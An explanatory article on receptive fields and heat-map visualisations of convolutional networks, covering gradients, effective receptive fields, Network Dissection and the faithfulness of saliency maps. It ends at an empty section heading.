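# Receptive-field and heat-map visualisations of what a convolutional network uses in an image

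## Convolutional networks and what a heat map of one shows

A convolutional neural network is a program that takes an image and returns a number for each of several classes, such as "cat" and "dog", or "benign" and "malignant". It computes those numbers using weights, often millions of them, and hardly any weight means anything to a person on its own. Researchers therefore draw pictures that relate the network's numbers to the image. A receptive-field map marks the pixels that can influence one chosen number inside the network. A heat map scores each pixel or region of a particular image by its importance to a particular output, and displays the scores as colours over the image. People often use a heat map to check whether a network that gave the right answer based its answer on the right part of the image.

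The term "receptive field" comes from physiology, where Charles Sherrington used it in 1906 for the area of a dog's skin from which he could set off a scratch reflex. In 1938 Haldan Keffer Hartline applied it to single nerve cells in the frog's retina, where a cell's receptive field is the area in which light alters its firing. From 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel mapped the receptive fields of cells further along the visual pathway, in the visual cortex. Some of these cells fire only in response to a bar of light at a particular angle, and Hubel and Wiesel proposed that cells at one level get their larger and more complicated receptive fields by combining the small ones of the level below. Their model inspired Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron of 1979, an artificial network for tasks such as reading handwritten characters, and the neocognitron in turn inspired the convolutional network.

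The best-known early heat maps of these networks date from the end of 2013. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded how the output changed at each position. A month later, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) published a gradient map in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Both papers cite earlier work: Erhan and colleagues had searched in 2009 for the input that most activates a given unit, and Baehrens and colleagues had applied a similar gradient technique to Bayesian classification in 2010. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to understand how and why these networks work because, they wrote, building better ones otherwise comes down to trial and error.

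### From pixels to a class score

A grey image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel, and a colour image is three such grids. A filter is a much smaller grid of weights, say 3 by 3. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products, usually plus a constant called the bias. The result is one number, called a unit. The network repeats this across the image, and the grid of results is called a feature map.

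Suppose the filter has −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right. Over a patch of even brightness, the products cancel and the unit is 0. Over a patch that is black (0) in its left and middle columns and white (1) in its right column, the unit is 3. So this filter produces high values along edges that are dark on the left and bright on the right. Nobody has to design such a filter, because training adjusts the weights. The first-layer filters of trained networks often end up as detectors of edges and blobs much like this one (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*).

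On a colour image, a "3 by 3" filter has 27 weights, nine for each colour, and in later layers it has nine for each feature map of the layer below. Because the weights are the same at every position, a pattern that moves two pixels to the right in the image moves two places to the right in the feature map, as long as the filter advances one pixel at a time. This step size is called the stride. A stride of 2 halves the width and height of the feature map, which saves a lot of computation but loses some detail. Zeiler and Fergus cut the first-layer stride of an earlier network from 4 to 2 because their pictures of its second layer showed artefacts from the large stride.

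Two more operations usually follow the filter. ReLU (short for rectified linear unit) sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0).$$

Without a nonlinear function between them, a stack of filter layers would collapse into a single weighted sum of the pixels. Max pooling then divides the feature map into small windows and keeps only the largest value in each. The result stays the same if a pattern shifts slightly within a window, so the pattern's exact position is lost.

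The network of Zeiler and Fergus, for example, takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. It applies 96 filters of 7 by 7 with a stride of 2, then ReLU, then max pooling over 3-by-3 windows, which leaves 96 feature maps of 55 by 55. After five layers of filters, there are 256 feature maps of only 6 by 6, and each unit in them depends on a large part of the image.

Networks differ in how they get from these last feature maps to the classes. Zeiler and Fergus fed all 9,216 values into further layers in which every unit takes a weighted sum of everything below. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used a simpler ending, global average pooling, which replaces each feature map by its average. A final linear layer multiplies each average by a weight and adds up the results. If $F_k$ is the average of feature map $k$, and $w_k^c$ is the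 weight that connects it to class $c$, the class score is

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k.$$

(Zhou and colleagues write $F_k$ as a sum over positions, which changes it only by a constant factor.) A class score can be any number, positive or negative. A last step called softmax turns all the class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Heat maps usually concern the score rather than the probability. Simonyan and colleagues preferred the score in another of their visualisations because a class can become more probable merely through a fall in the other classes' scores.

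Global pooling discards information about where in the image a pattern occurred. Birchfield trained two small networks to tell a plus sign from a circle, with the shapes always near the centre of the image, and then tested them on shapes near the corners. The convolutional network, which ended in global pooling (it kept the maximum of each feature map, where Zhou and colleagues take the average), got every test image right. The other network, which had no filters, got 73.3% right. The convolutional network did better because its final decision depended only on whether a pattern occurred somewhere. This helps a classifier, but it also means that the class score doesn't show where the evidence was, so a heat map has to recover the location from earlier in the network.

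### The gradient

Many methods use gradients to find what a network uses in an image. The gradient of an output with respect to an input is the change in the output per small change in that input, with all other inputs held fixed. If a pixel has a gradient of 0.5, brightening it by 0.01 raises the output score by about 0.005, and if the gradient is −0.5, the score falls by the same amount.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, with one gradient for each. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all of these gradients in one pass from the output back to the image. For each input value, it multiplies the slopes of the steps along every path to the output, then adds the products. The slopes of a weighted sum are its weights. The slope of ReLU is 1 where the incoming value is positive and 0 where it is negative, so no gradient passes back through a unit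 that ReLU has set to zero.

If a score is a weighted sum of pixels, its gradient is the list of weights, which is the same for every image. In a real network, the gradient differs from image to image. Simonyan and colleagues used it to approximate the network with a weighted sum that closely matches the class score for images very near the given one. The approximation can fail for larger changes. For example, take a single input $a$ and the output $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a - 1)$. At $a = 0.3$, both the output and the gradient are 0, which suggests that $a$ makes no difference, but raising $a$ to 1 increases the output to 1.

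### Three questions behind the maps

People use these pictures to answer three questions, and a good deal of confusion comes from taking an answer to one for an answer to another:

- Which pixels could influence this unit? The architecture fixes the outer limits before any image arrives, because a unit can only depend on pixels that some chain of filters and pooling windows connects to it.
- Which pixels influenced this output, for this image? Heat maps are meant for this.
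- How did the network use those pixels? It might have needed all of them together, or any one of them might have been enough.

What a heat map shows also depends on which value in the network it is computed for. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's examples, a photograph of a car, the feature map with the strongest response in the fifth layer responded most to the lettering on the bodywork, but the probability of the correct class was most sensitive to the wheel. Looking only at that feature map would give the wrong idea of what the classification depended on. Even the heat map for the class probability does not show how the network used the wheel.

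Writers often say that a heat map shows a network's "attention", or where the network "looks". Here, attention means the region of the image that an output depends on. The term has a different meaning in transformers (the architecture behind large language models), where attention layers mix information between positions. The convolutional networks described above have no such layers.

### Faithfulness and localisation

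A heat map can be good in two different ways. It is faithful if it marks the regions that affect the model's output, and it localises well if it overlaps the region a person has marked, such as the object or the lesion.

Birchfield's textbook has a recent example of a map that shows what a network used without outlining the object. He took small photographs of cats and automobiles, 300 training images of each, and put a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top-left corner of every automobile image. A network trained on these images reached 98.0% accuracy on test images with the marker and 63.0% without it, so it had clearly come to depend on the square. On the marked test images, the peak of the gradient map fell inside the square 96% of the time. The peak fell there 100% of the time with Grad-CAM, a method that combines late feature maps into a coarse heat map. For a second network, trained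 without the marker, the rate was 0% with both methods. The accuracy figures are independent evidence that the first network's maps correctly show what it used, even though they are useless as outlines of a car.

One of his results is harder to read. On images without any marker, Grad-CAM still peaked in that corner 92% of the time. Birchfield counts this in the method's favour, as a sign that it can catch the shortcut even when the trigger is absent. It is at least odd for a map of the evidence in an image to peak where the evidence is missing. (The preface credits a language model with writing most of the book, so the figures deserve a rerun before anyone leans on them. The code is public.)

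An ordinary edge detector, run on a photograph of a white cup against a black cloth, traces the cup neatly. The tracing would look convincing as a heat map for a network that recognises cups, but it would be the same if the network's weights were random. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, draws this comparison for heat-map methods whose results barely depend on the model.

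Researchers have conflated localisation and faithfulness from the start. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with large gradients to lie on the object, and they entered their maps in a contest for locating objects. That expectation is reasonable for a network that relies on the object, but it fails for one like Birchfield's, which is the kind people most want a heat map to expose. Localisation is also much easier to measure, since anybody can draw a box around a cup, while there is no ground truth for what a heat map should mark. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change the image or the network and check what happens.

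### Two networks small enough to work out by hand

With a real network nobody knows the full computation in advance, so it is hard to tell whether a heat map has described it well. Two tiny networks avoid the problem. Imagine an image with a left patch and a right patch, and a filter for some pattern, a stripe for instance. Let $x_1$ be the strength of the pattern in the left patch and $x_2$ its strength in the right patch, each from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). The networks, EITHER and BOTH, compute

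$$\mathrm{EITHER} = \min(x_1 + x_2,\ 1), \qquad \mathrm{BOTH} = \max(x_1 + x_2 - 1,\ 0).$$

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | EITHER | BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each network outputs 1 when the pattern is fully present in both patches and 0 when it is absent from both. In intermediate cases, one stripe is enough for EITHER to output 1, while BOTH needs the two stripes together.

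Each takes a single ReLU. BOTH already has the right form, since $\max(x_1 + x_2 - 1, 0)$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. For EITHER, compute how far the sum falls short of 1 and subtract the shortfall from 1:

$$\mathrm{EITHER} = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2).$$

If the sum is 0.7, the shortfall is 0.3 and the output is 0.7. If the sum is 1 or more, ReLU sets the shortfall to zero and the output stays at 1. Since $x_1 + x_2$ is twice the average of a feature map with two positions, both networks use only parts this section has introduced: a filter, global average pooling, a ReLU and a final linear step.

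Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, use the same two formulas as the "or" and the "and" of a logic whose truth values run continuously from 0 to 1. When the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, the formulas reduce to the ordinary "or" and "and". The two networks can differ only in the value of one bias. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) describes a unit that adds its weighted inputs and a bias, then clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. With both weights at 1, a bias of 0 makes that unit EITHER and a bias of −1 makes it BOTH.

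Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) had already used the same two-input network as EITHER in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* to show a weakness in several heat-map methods of the time. Such a simple example can prove that a method can make a particular mistake, but experiments are needed to find out how often the method makes it on trained networks, which have thousands of units.

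## Which pixels can influence a unit, and by how much

A unit in the first layer of a convolutional network depends on the small patch of pixels under its filter. A unit in the second layer depends on several first-layer units, each with its own patch, so a larger region of the image can affect it. This region grows with every further layer. All the pixels that the architecture connects to a unit make up its theoretical receptive field, whose size follows from the widths and strides of the filters and can be calculated before training. But the pixels inside the field differ greatly in how strongly they affect the unit, and measuring those differences requires the network's weights and usually some images.

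### The size of the theoretical receptive field

The easiest way to get the size is to count backwards from a single unit. Suppose that $r$ neighbouring units in one row of some layer can affect it, and that this layer has a filter $k$ wide and a stride of $s$. The first of the $r$ units reads $k$ positions of the layer below. Each further unit sits one stride along and extends the range by $s$ positions, so the range in the layer below is $k + (r-1)s$ wide. Starting from $r = 1$ and repeating this step down to the image gives

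$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i,$$

where $k_l$ and $s_l$ are the filter width and stride of layer $l$, counted from the image, and $L$ is the number of layers. The product of the earlier strides is the distance in pixels between two neighbouring positions in the feature map that layer $l$ reads. A filter $k_l$ wide reaches $k_l - 1$ of these steps further than a single position does. Pooling windows count as filters, and ReLU counts as a filter of width 1, which adds nothing. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the formula and supply a program that applies it to common networks.

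(The terms vary between papers. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, use "effective receptive field" for every pixel that can possibly influence a unit, which is the theoretical field here.)

VGG-16, which Simonyan and Zisserman published in 2014, is a convenient example because it has only one path from image to output and only two kinds of layer before its final classifier. Its 13 filter layers all use 3-by-3 filters with a stride of 1. They are in five blocks, each ending with max pooling over 2-by-2 windows with a stride of 2. Each filter layer therefore adds two steps to the receptive field, while each pooling layer adds one and doubles the length of the steps that follow.

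| Block | Filter layers | Step (pixels) | Filters add | Field after filters | Pooling adds | Field after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 24 | 40 | 4 | 44 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 48 | 92 | 8 | 100 |
| 5 | 3 | 16 | 96 | 196 | 16 | 212 |

On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a unit in the last filter layer has a theoretical receptive field 196 pixels wide, which grows to 212 after the last pooling. The last three filter layers (96 pixels) and the pooling just before them (8 pixels) account for more than half of the 196, because each step at that depth covers many pixels.

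The feature maps of the last filter layer have 14 by 14 positions, 16 pixels apart. Each position's receptive field is centred on a square of 16 by 16 pixels but has about 150 times that square's area. Some heat maps enlarge the 14-by-14 grid to the size of the image, painting each value over its small square, which can put the evidence in the wrong place.

All but the four middle units of the 14-by-14 grid also have fields that extend beyond the image. VGG-16 surrounds each feature map with a border of zeros, called padding, so that a 3-by-3 filter does not shrink the map. The top-left unit's field begins 90 pixels to the left of the image and 90 pixels above it, so only 106 by 106 of its positions are real pixels.

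Araujo and colleagues list receptive-field sizes for networks from 2014 to 2017. The field is 195 pixels for their version of AlexNet, 483 for ResNet-50, 1,507 for ResNet-152 and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet-v2. The last three networks have several paths from the image to a unit, and the path with the largest field determines the size, provided that all paths centre on the same point. Where they don't, two neighbouring units can have fields of different sizes. In a toy network that Araujo and colleagues construct, one unit depends on six input values and the next on five.

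From ResNet-50 onwards, the theoretical field of a late unit is wider than a 224-pixel image. The class score depends on every position in the last feature maps, so its theoretical field is the whole image in nearly every classifier, including VGG-16. A theoretical field that covers the whole image rules out no pixels, so it doesn't help identify what a decision depended on.

Receptive-field size still matters to people who design networks. Araujo and colleagues plotted accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, against field size and found a roughly logarithmic relationship, with smaller gains as fields get larger. They conjecture that a large field is necessary for recognising objects but not sufficient. They acknowledge that the comparison can't settle this, because the networks also differ in depth, number of filters and much else. MobileNet, for example,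 has a larger field than VGG-16 (315 pixels against 212) and is almost as accurate with one twenty-seventh of the computation.

### Why pixels near the centre matter more

Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked how influence spreads over the theoretical field. They took the unit at the centre of a layer, $y_{0,0}$, and measured the influence of the pixel $x_{i,j}$ by the gradient

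$$\frac{\partial y_{0,0}}{\partial x_{i,j}}.$$

To compute each pixel's influence, they set the gradient to 1 at the central unit and 0 at every other position of its layer, then backpropagated it to the image. The resulting gradient generally changes with the image, so most of their results are averages over inputs. The effective receptive field is the region whose pixels have a non-negligible influence by this measure.

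A small case shows why the influence is uneven. Take a one-dimensional image and three layers, each with a filter 3 wide whose weights are all 1/3, and leave out ReLU. The theoretical field is $1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7$ pixels. One layer below the unit, three positions each have an influence of 1/3. Each of those positions passes a third of its influence to three positions further down, and the shares overlap, giving 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 out of 9. After the last layer, the seven pixels have influences of

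$$1,\ 3,\ 6,\ 7,\ 6,\ 3,\ 1 \quad \text{out of } 27.$$

These numbers count the paths from each pixel to the unit. Each outermost pixel has one path, which goes as far sideways as possible in every layer, while the central pixel has seven. On a two-dimensional image with square filters, the horizontal and vertical numbers multiply, so the central pixel has 49 times the influence of a corner pixel. The middle 9 of the 49 pixels have just under half of the total influence.

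With more layers, the profile approaches a Gaussian (bell curve). A pixel's share of the influence equals the probability that a random path from the unit down to the image ends at that pixel. In each layer, the path goes one position left, straight down or one position right, with probability 1/3 each. Its end point is therefore a sum of independent random steps, one per layer, and by the central limit theorem the sum of many such steps is approximately Gaussian.

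The same picture gives the width. The variances of independent steps add up, and with equal weights a single step has a variance of $(k^2-1)/12$. After $n$ layers, the standard deviation is therefore

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n\,(k^2-1)}{12}}.$$

Width grows with the square root of the number of layers because steps to the left and right partly cancel. The theoretical field, which is as wide as the two most extreme paths allow, grows in proportion to the number of layers. For filters 3 wide, the formula gives these widths:

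| Layers | Theoretical width | $\sigma$ | Width within $2\sigma$ of the centre | Share of theoretical width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 1.4 | 5.7 | 81% |
| 5 | 11 | 1.8 | 7.3 | 66% |
| 10 | 21 | 2.6 | 10.3 | 49% |
| 20 | 41 | 3.7 | 14.6 | 36% |
| 40 | 81 | 5.2 | 20.7 | 26% |

Quadrupling the number of layers only doubles the width of the effective field, so it fills a smaller fraction of the theoretical field as the network gets deeper. This surprised Luo and colleagues. The 26% in the last row is a fraction of the width, and corresponds to about 6.5% of the area.

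This derivation assumes that the weights are positive and the same in every layer, and that there is no ReLU. Real networks don't meet these assumptions. Luo and colleagues extend the derivation to random weights with a mean of zero, which networks usually have before training. The average gradient at every pixel is then zero because positive and negative values cancel. But the variance of the gradient spreads from layer to layer just as the influence does with equal weights, so the typical size of the gradient still falls off from the centre like a Gaussian. Under some further simplifying assumptions, ReLU only multiplies this variance by a constant. They have no proof for trained networks, whose weights are fixed and of mixed sign, and only observe that the result seems to hold reasonably well there too.

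### Measurements, before and after training

Luo and colleagues first tested the theory on networks built for the purpose, with 3-by-3 filters and up to 40 layers in the examples they show. They counted a pixel as part of the effective field if its influence exceeded 4.55% of the central pixel's, and took the square root of the number of such pixels as the field's size. The theory predicts that this size grows with the number of layers $n$ as $n^{0.5}$ and that its ratio to the theoretical field falls as $n^{-0.5}$. The fitted exponents were 0.56 and −0.43. The fields were clean Gaussians without ReLU and somewhat ragged with it, partly because a central unit that ReLU has set to zero passes no gradient back.

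They then trained two ResNets. The first classified the 32-by-32-pixel images of CIFAR-10 with 89% accuracy. Its theoretical field was 74 by 74 pixels, more than twice as wide as the image, yet its effective field did not fill the image even after training. The second labelled street scenes pixel by pixel and had a theoretical field 505 pixels across. Training widened its effective field from about 100 pixels to nearly 150, but the field still covered less than a tenth of the theoretical area.

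ResNets have unusually small effective fields for their depth because of their skip connections. Each block in a ResNet adds its unchanged input to the output of its filter layers, so a path from a pixel to a late unit can go through the block's filters or around them. With 16 blocks there are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ combinations, and only one, which determines the theoretical field, goes through the filters of every block. The most common combinations (12,870 of them) go through the filters of exactly eight blocks, and the spread of such a path is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ than that of the path through all 16. In their supplement, Luo and colleagues treat the effective field as a sum of Gaussians, one for each possible number of skipped blocks, weighted by how many combinations skip that number. They have no exact formula for the field's width, but it must be smaller than the width of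 the widest Gaussian.

Subsampling and dilation, by contrast, enlarge the effective field. Subsampling uses a stride above 1, which makes every later step cover more pixels. Dilation spreads a filter's weights apart, so that a filter 3 wide with a dilation of 2 spans 5 positions. Luo and colleagues replaced three of 15 ordinary filter layers, either with filters of stride 2 or with filters dilated by 2, 4 and 8. Both changes enlarged the effective field considerably, and dilation also made it rectangular. *Dilated convolution with learnable spacings* (2021) compares versions of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network whose standard filters are 7 by 7. It finds that a dilation of 2 enlarges the effective field but also produces a grid pattern in it, where some pixels matter much less than their neighbours only because of the spacing of the weights.

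Luo and colleagues also tried to widen the effective receptive field by initialising each filter with smaller weights at the centre and larger ones at the edges. Training was 30% faster in a few runs on CIFAR-10, but the benefit was not reliable. Changing the weights changes the variance each layer adds, but the field's shape still tends to a Gaussian over many layers.

### Large filters and recent measurements

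In the formula for $\sigma$, width grows almost in proportion to the filter size $k$ but only with the square root of the depth $n$. One layer with a filter 31 wide has the same 31-pixel theoretical field as 15 layers with filters 3 wide. With equal weights, the standard deviation is 8.9 pixels for the single layer and 3.2 for the stack. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) uses this scaling to argue that a few very large filters are better than many small ones for producing a large effective field. Its network, RepLKNet, has filters of up to 31 by 31.

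The paper also introduced a method for measuring the field that others have copied. The method enlarges images to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, computes each pixel's contribution to the central point of the last feature map, and adds up the contributions over many images. It then finds the smallest rectangle that contains a given share of the total. *FFNet* (2024) reports these figures for a ConvNeXt model: 20% of the contribution lies within 2.2% of the image area, 50% within 7.9%, and 99% within 64.6%. The 99% rectangle is about eight times as large as the 50% one. For an exact Gaussian the factor would be about seven, so this trained network's profile is close to the theoretical one, with slightly more influence far from the centre. *Convolutional Networks with Oriented 1D Kernels* (2023), which averaged over 1,000 images, also found that ConvNeXt's field was concentrated around the centre. Replacing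 the square filters with long, one-dimensional ones widened the field, mostly along the horizontal and vertical directions.

The benefit of a larger effective field is less clear than these papers suggest. *PeLK* (2024) credits its network's accuracy to its very large effective field, but its own comparison of filter sizes supports this only weakly. Accuracy on 224-pixel images was 81.6%, 81.6% and 81.2% with filters of up to 51 by 51, 101 by 101 and 151 by 151 respectively. On 384-pixel images it was 82.7%, 83.0% and 82.8%. At these sizes, larger filters improve accuracy little or not at all. The paper's pictures of the effective field also come from 1,024-pixel images, which are much larger than those used to measure accuracy.

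Luo and colleagues regarded the Gaussian profile as a problem and listed their remedies under "Reduce the Gaussian Damage". *UniConvNet* (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach, combining fields of several sizes to widen the effective field while influence still falls off from the centre like a Gaussian. This fall-off may be useful because it keeps the information at each position mostly about nearby pixels. Luo and colleagues themselves compared it to the fovea, the part of the retina with the sharpest vision.

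The effective field can also help check whether a network has learnt the right kind of rule, if we know in advance how far influence should reach. In *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution*, Lan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet to predict how the grains in a metal change over time. The equations behind their training data are local, meaning that the next value at a point depends only on its surroundings. They measured the effective field with gradients and confirmed that the trained network also depended on local surroundings. They think this partly explains why it could predict much larger samples and much longer times than those in its training data. The same check isn't available for a network that recognises cats, because we have no equations for how far influence should reach.

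In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Glaszner and Zach (2025) trained five networks to generate medical scans of 320 by 320 pixels, with theoretical fields of 49, 143, 331 and, for two of the networks, over 640 pixels. (Above 640, every pixel can affect every other.) The two networks with the smallest fields produced convincing details up to roughly the size of their field but couldn't arrange them into a whole knee or chest. They did put the knee in the right place, which Glaszner and Zach attribute to padding, since the border of zeros reveals how near the edge of the image is. When the networks had to reconstruct incomplete scans, those with large fields did slightly better on the kind of scan they had trained on, but those with small fields did better on other kinds, by a larger margin. The networks with smaller fields also had fewer layers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of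 field size.

Object detectors combine feature maps from several depths to find things of very different sizes, so they have to account for differences in receptive-field size. Lee, Lee and Kang (2026) point out in *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* that positions in one map and the next coarser one depend on regions of different sizes, which makes it unreliable to match them one to one. They therefore average the finer map over windows twice as wide before comparing the two, because the stride between the maps is 2. Their full method, of which this alignment is only one part, raised the average precision of the detectors they tested by between 0.5 and 2.1 points.

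### Finding the pattern that excites a feature map

The effective receptive field gives the region that influences a unit but not the pattern that the unit responds to. To find the pattern, researchers usually run many images through the network and collect the patches that produce the highest values. Since all units in one feature map share their weights, it makes sense to collect patches for the feature map as a whole. (The papers in this area call a whole feature map a "unit".)

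Choosing the patch size is difficult. In AlexNet, the theoretical receptive field at the end of the last block is 195 pixels wide, so a patch of that size shows most of the photograph. If the top patches for a feature map all show bedrooms, the map might be responding to beds, lamps, pillows or a certain kind of light.

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) narrowed the patches down by experiment. They used two AlexNet networks, one trained to name objects in 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and the other to name scenes, such as "bedroom" or "art gallery", in 2.4 million photographs from 205 categories. For a given feature map, they took the images that excited it most from a pool of 200,000. They then covered a square of 11 by 11 pixels with a random pattern, ran the image through the network again, and recorded how much the activation changed.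 A large change meant that the covered pixels mattered. Moving the square 3 pixels at a time gave about 5,000 altered copies of each image. Finally, they shifted each image's map of changes to put the most excited position at the centre, and averaged the maps.

The resulting fields were much smaller than the theoretical ones, and more so in later layers:

| Layer | Theoretical width (pixels) | Measured, scene network | Measured, object network |
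|---|---|---|---|
| First pooling | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 |
| Second pooling | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 |
| Third filter layer | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 |
| Fourth filter layer | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 |
| Last pooling | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 |

The measured width falls from 94% of the theoretical width at the first pooling layer to 37% at the last. This is good evidence for the shrinking share that Luo and colleagues derived two years later, because it was measured by changing the images shown to trained networks, without using gradients. The two networks had learnt different tasks yet have almost the same average widths, which suggests that the architecture largely determines the average width. Individual feature maps vary much more, with a spread of about 20 pixels in the last layer. The figures for the earliest layers are less certain, because a covering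 square 11 pixels wide is too coarse to measure an 18-pixel field precisely.

Zhou and colleagues then used these narrowed regions to ask online workers what each feature map responds to. For each map, a worker looked at the 60 image segments with the highest activation, named what they had in common, marked those that did not fit, and chose one of six levels from "simple elements and colors" up to "scenes". The worker also had to reject three planted images. In each layer, about 60% of the feature maps got a label that fitted more than 75% of their segments. Feature maps in early layers mostly got labels for colours and simple shapes, while those in later layers got many more labels for objects.

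The scene network was never given object labels, yet of the 256 feature maps in its last layer, 15 responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each of a different type. Zhou and colleagues found that the number of feature maps per object correlated at 0.54 with how common the object is in scenes, and at 0.84 with how often it is the most useful object for recognising a scene category. So the network seems to have developed detectors for the objects that help with its task. However, 115 of the feature maps did not detect objects, and Zhou and colleagues could not rule out that textures or parts of objects also help the network recognise scenes.

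### Matching feature maps to labelled concepts

Asking people about every feature map is slow, and their answers are hard to compare between networks. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) instead uses Broden, a data set in which people had already labelled images with colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. The method treats each feature map as an outline of one of these concepts and measures how accurate the outline is.

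First it runs every image in the data set through the network and finds, for each feature map, the threshold that only 0.5% of its values exceed. It enlarges the feature map to the size of the image and marks every position above the threshold. Then it compares the marked region $M$ with the region $L$ that people labelled with a concept, using the size of the overlap divided by the size of the two regions taken together:

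$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}.$$

The sums run over all relevant images in the data set, not over one image at a time. If the intersection-over-union score exceeds 0.04 for a concept, the feature map counts as a detector for that concept. If several concepts exceed the threshold, the feature map takes the label of the one with the highest score.

A threshold of 0.04 is low. Two regions of equal size reach it when just under 8% of each overlaps the other. The threshold is low partly because of the 0.5% rule: a feature map that marks so few positions can't cover much of a common concept such as "sky", even if all its marks fall on sky. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. The counts are therefore more useful for comparing networks than for determining how many feature maps "mean" something.

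Bau and colleagues also checked the labels with human raters, using an AlexNet trained on scenes. Of the feature maps in the last filter layer that people could interpret, raters accepted the automatic label for 71% and labels written by other people for 91%. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues call the automatic labels comparable to human ones at the last layer, which seems generous given the 20-point gap. They attribute the poor first-layer result to a lack of suitable concepts in the Broden data set. A feature map scores badly if the data set has no label for what it responds to, even if it responds consistently.

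People labelled one feature map "windows", but the method assigned it the texture "chequered". They labelled another "horizontal lines", and the method assigned it "crosswalk". Both labels in each pair may fit the same pixels, because a region alone does not show which of its properties the feature map responds to.

Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that random mixtures of feature maps were as interpretable as individual ones. If so, labelling individual maps would reveal little about how the network divides up its work. Bau and colleagues tested this by replacing the 256 feature maps of AlexNet's last filter layer with 256 random mixtures. They used a rotation, a kind of mixing that loses no information and that the next layer can undo exactly, so the network's accuracy can't change. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Individual feature maps therefore line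 up with human concepts far more often than chance would produce, although the network doesn't need this alignment to work equally well.

Other comparisons support the same conclusion. A network with batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer to speed up training, was slightly more accurate than one without it (50.5% against 50.0%) but had markedly fewer detectors. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more detectors than networks trained to recognise objects, perhaps because a scene consists of several objects. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors. This is what a sound method should find, because the network never received colour as an input.

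### What an average over images leaves out

Most of these maps describe what a unit or feature map does across many images, and this average can be quite wrong for a particular image. *A General Decoupled Learning Framework for Parameterized Image Operators* (2019) examines a network that imitates a smoothing filter of adjustable strength, which flattens small variations in an image but keeps its strong edges. At a point on a strong edge, the effective field was small at every strength. Away from edges, it grew as the smoothing got stronger and stayed mostly within the object's outline. The theoretical field was the same in every case. Averaging the effective fields over many positions would give a smooth blob that is too large for edges, too small for flat regions, and unrelated to the outline of any object.

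Averaging also removes the difference between EITHER and BOTH, the two small networks from the previous section. EITHER is $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$, so its gradient with respect to each patch is 1 while the sum is below 1, and 0 above that. BOTH is $\max(x_1 + x_2 - 1, 0)$, so its gradients are 0 while the sum is below 1, and 1 above that. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the sum is below 1 half of the time, so the average gradient is 0.5 for each patch in both networks. Their effective receptive fields are identical, even though EITHER needs only one stripe and BOTH needs two.

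A unit can also respond strongly to something that has little effect on the network's decision, as in Zeiler and Fergus's photograph of a car. A feature map whose weight in the class score is near zero hardly affects the score, however sharply its own field stands out. In the scene network, six feature maps respond to lamps, but their fields and labels contain no information about the score for "bedroom", so they can't show that the network recognises bedrooms partly by their lamps.

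Zhou and colleagues ran a separate experiment to find which objects affect the network's output. They took photographs in which people had outlined every object and removed the objects one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal least lowered the correct scene's score, until the network misclassified the scene. The simplified bedroom images still contained the bed in 87% of cases, a wall in 28% and a window in 21%. These percentages concern the output of the whole network, so they could not be obtained from a map of a single unit.

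## Heat maps computed from gradients

Zhou and colleagues had to rerun their scene network each time they removed an object from a photograph. Backpropagation takes much less computation because it computes the gradients for all the pixels in one pass. The methods in this section either average gradients or change how backpropagation computes them. These changes often produce clearer pictures, but some also make the picture depend much less on the class it is supposed to explain.

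### The plain gradient

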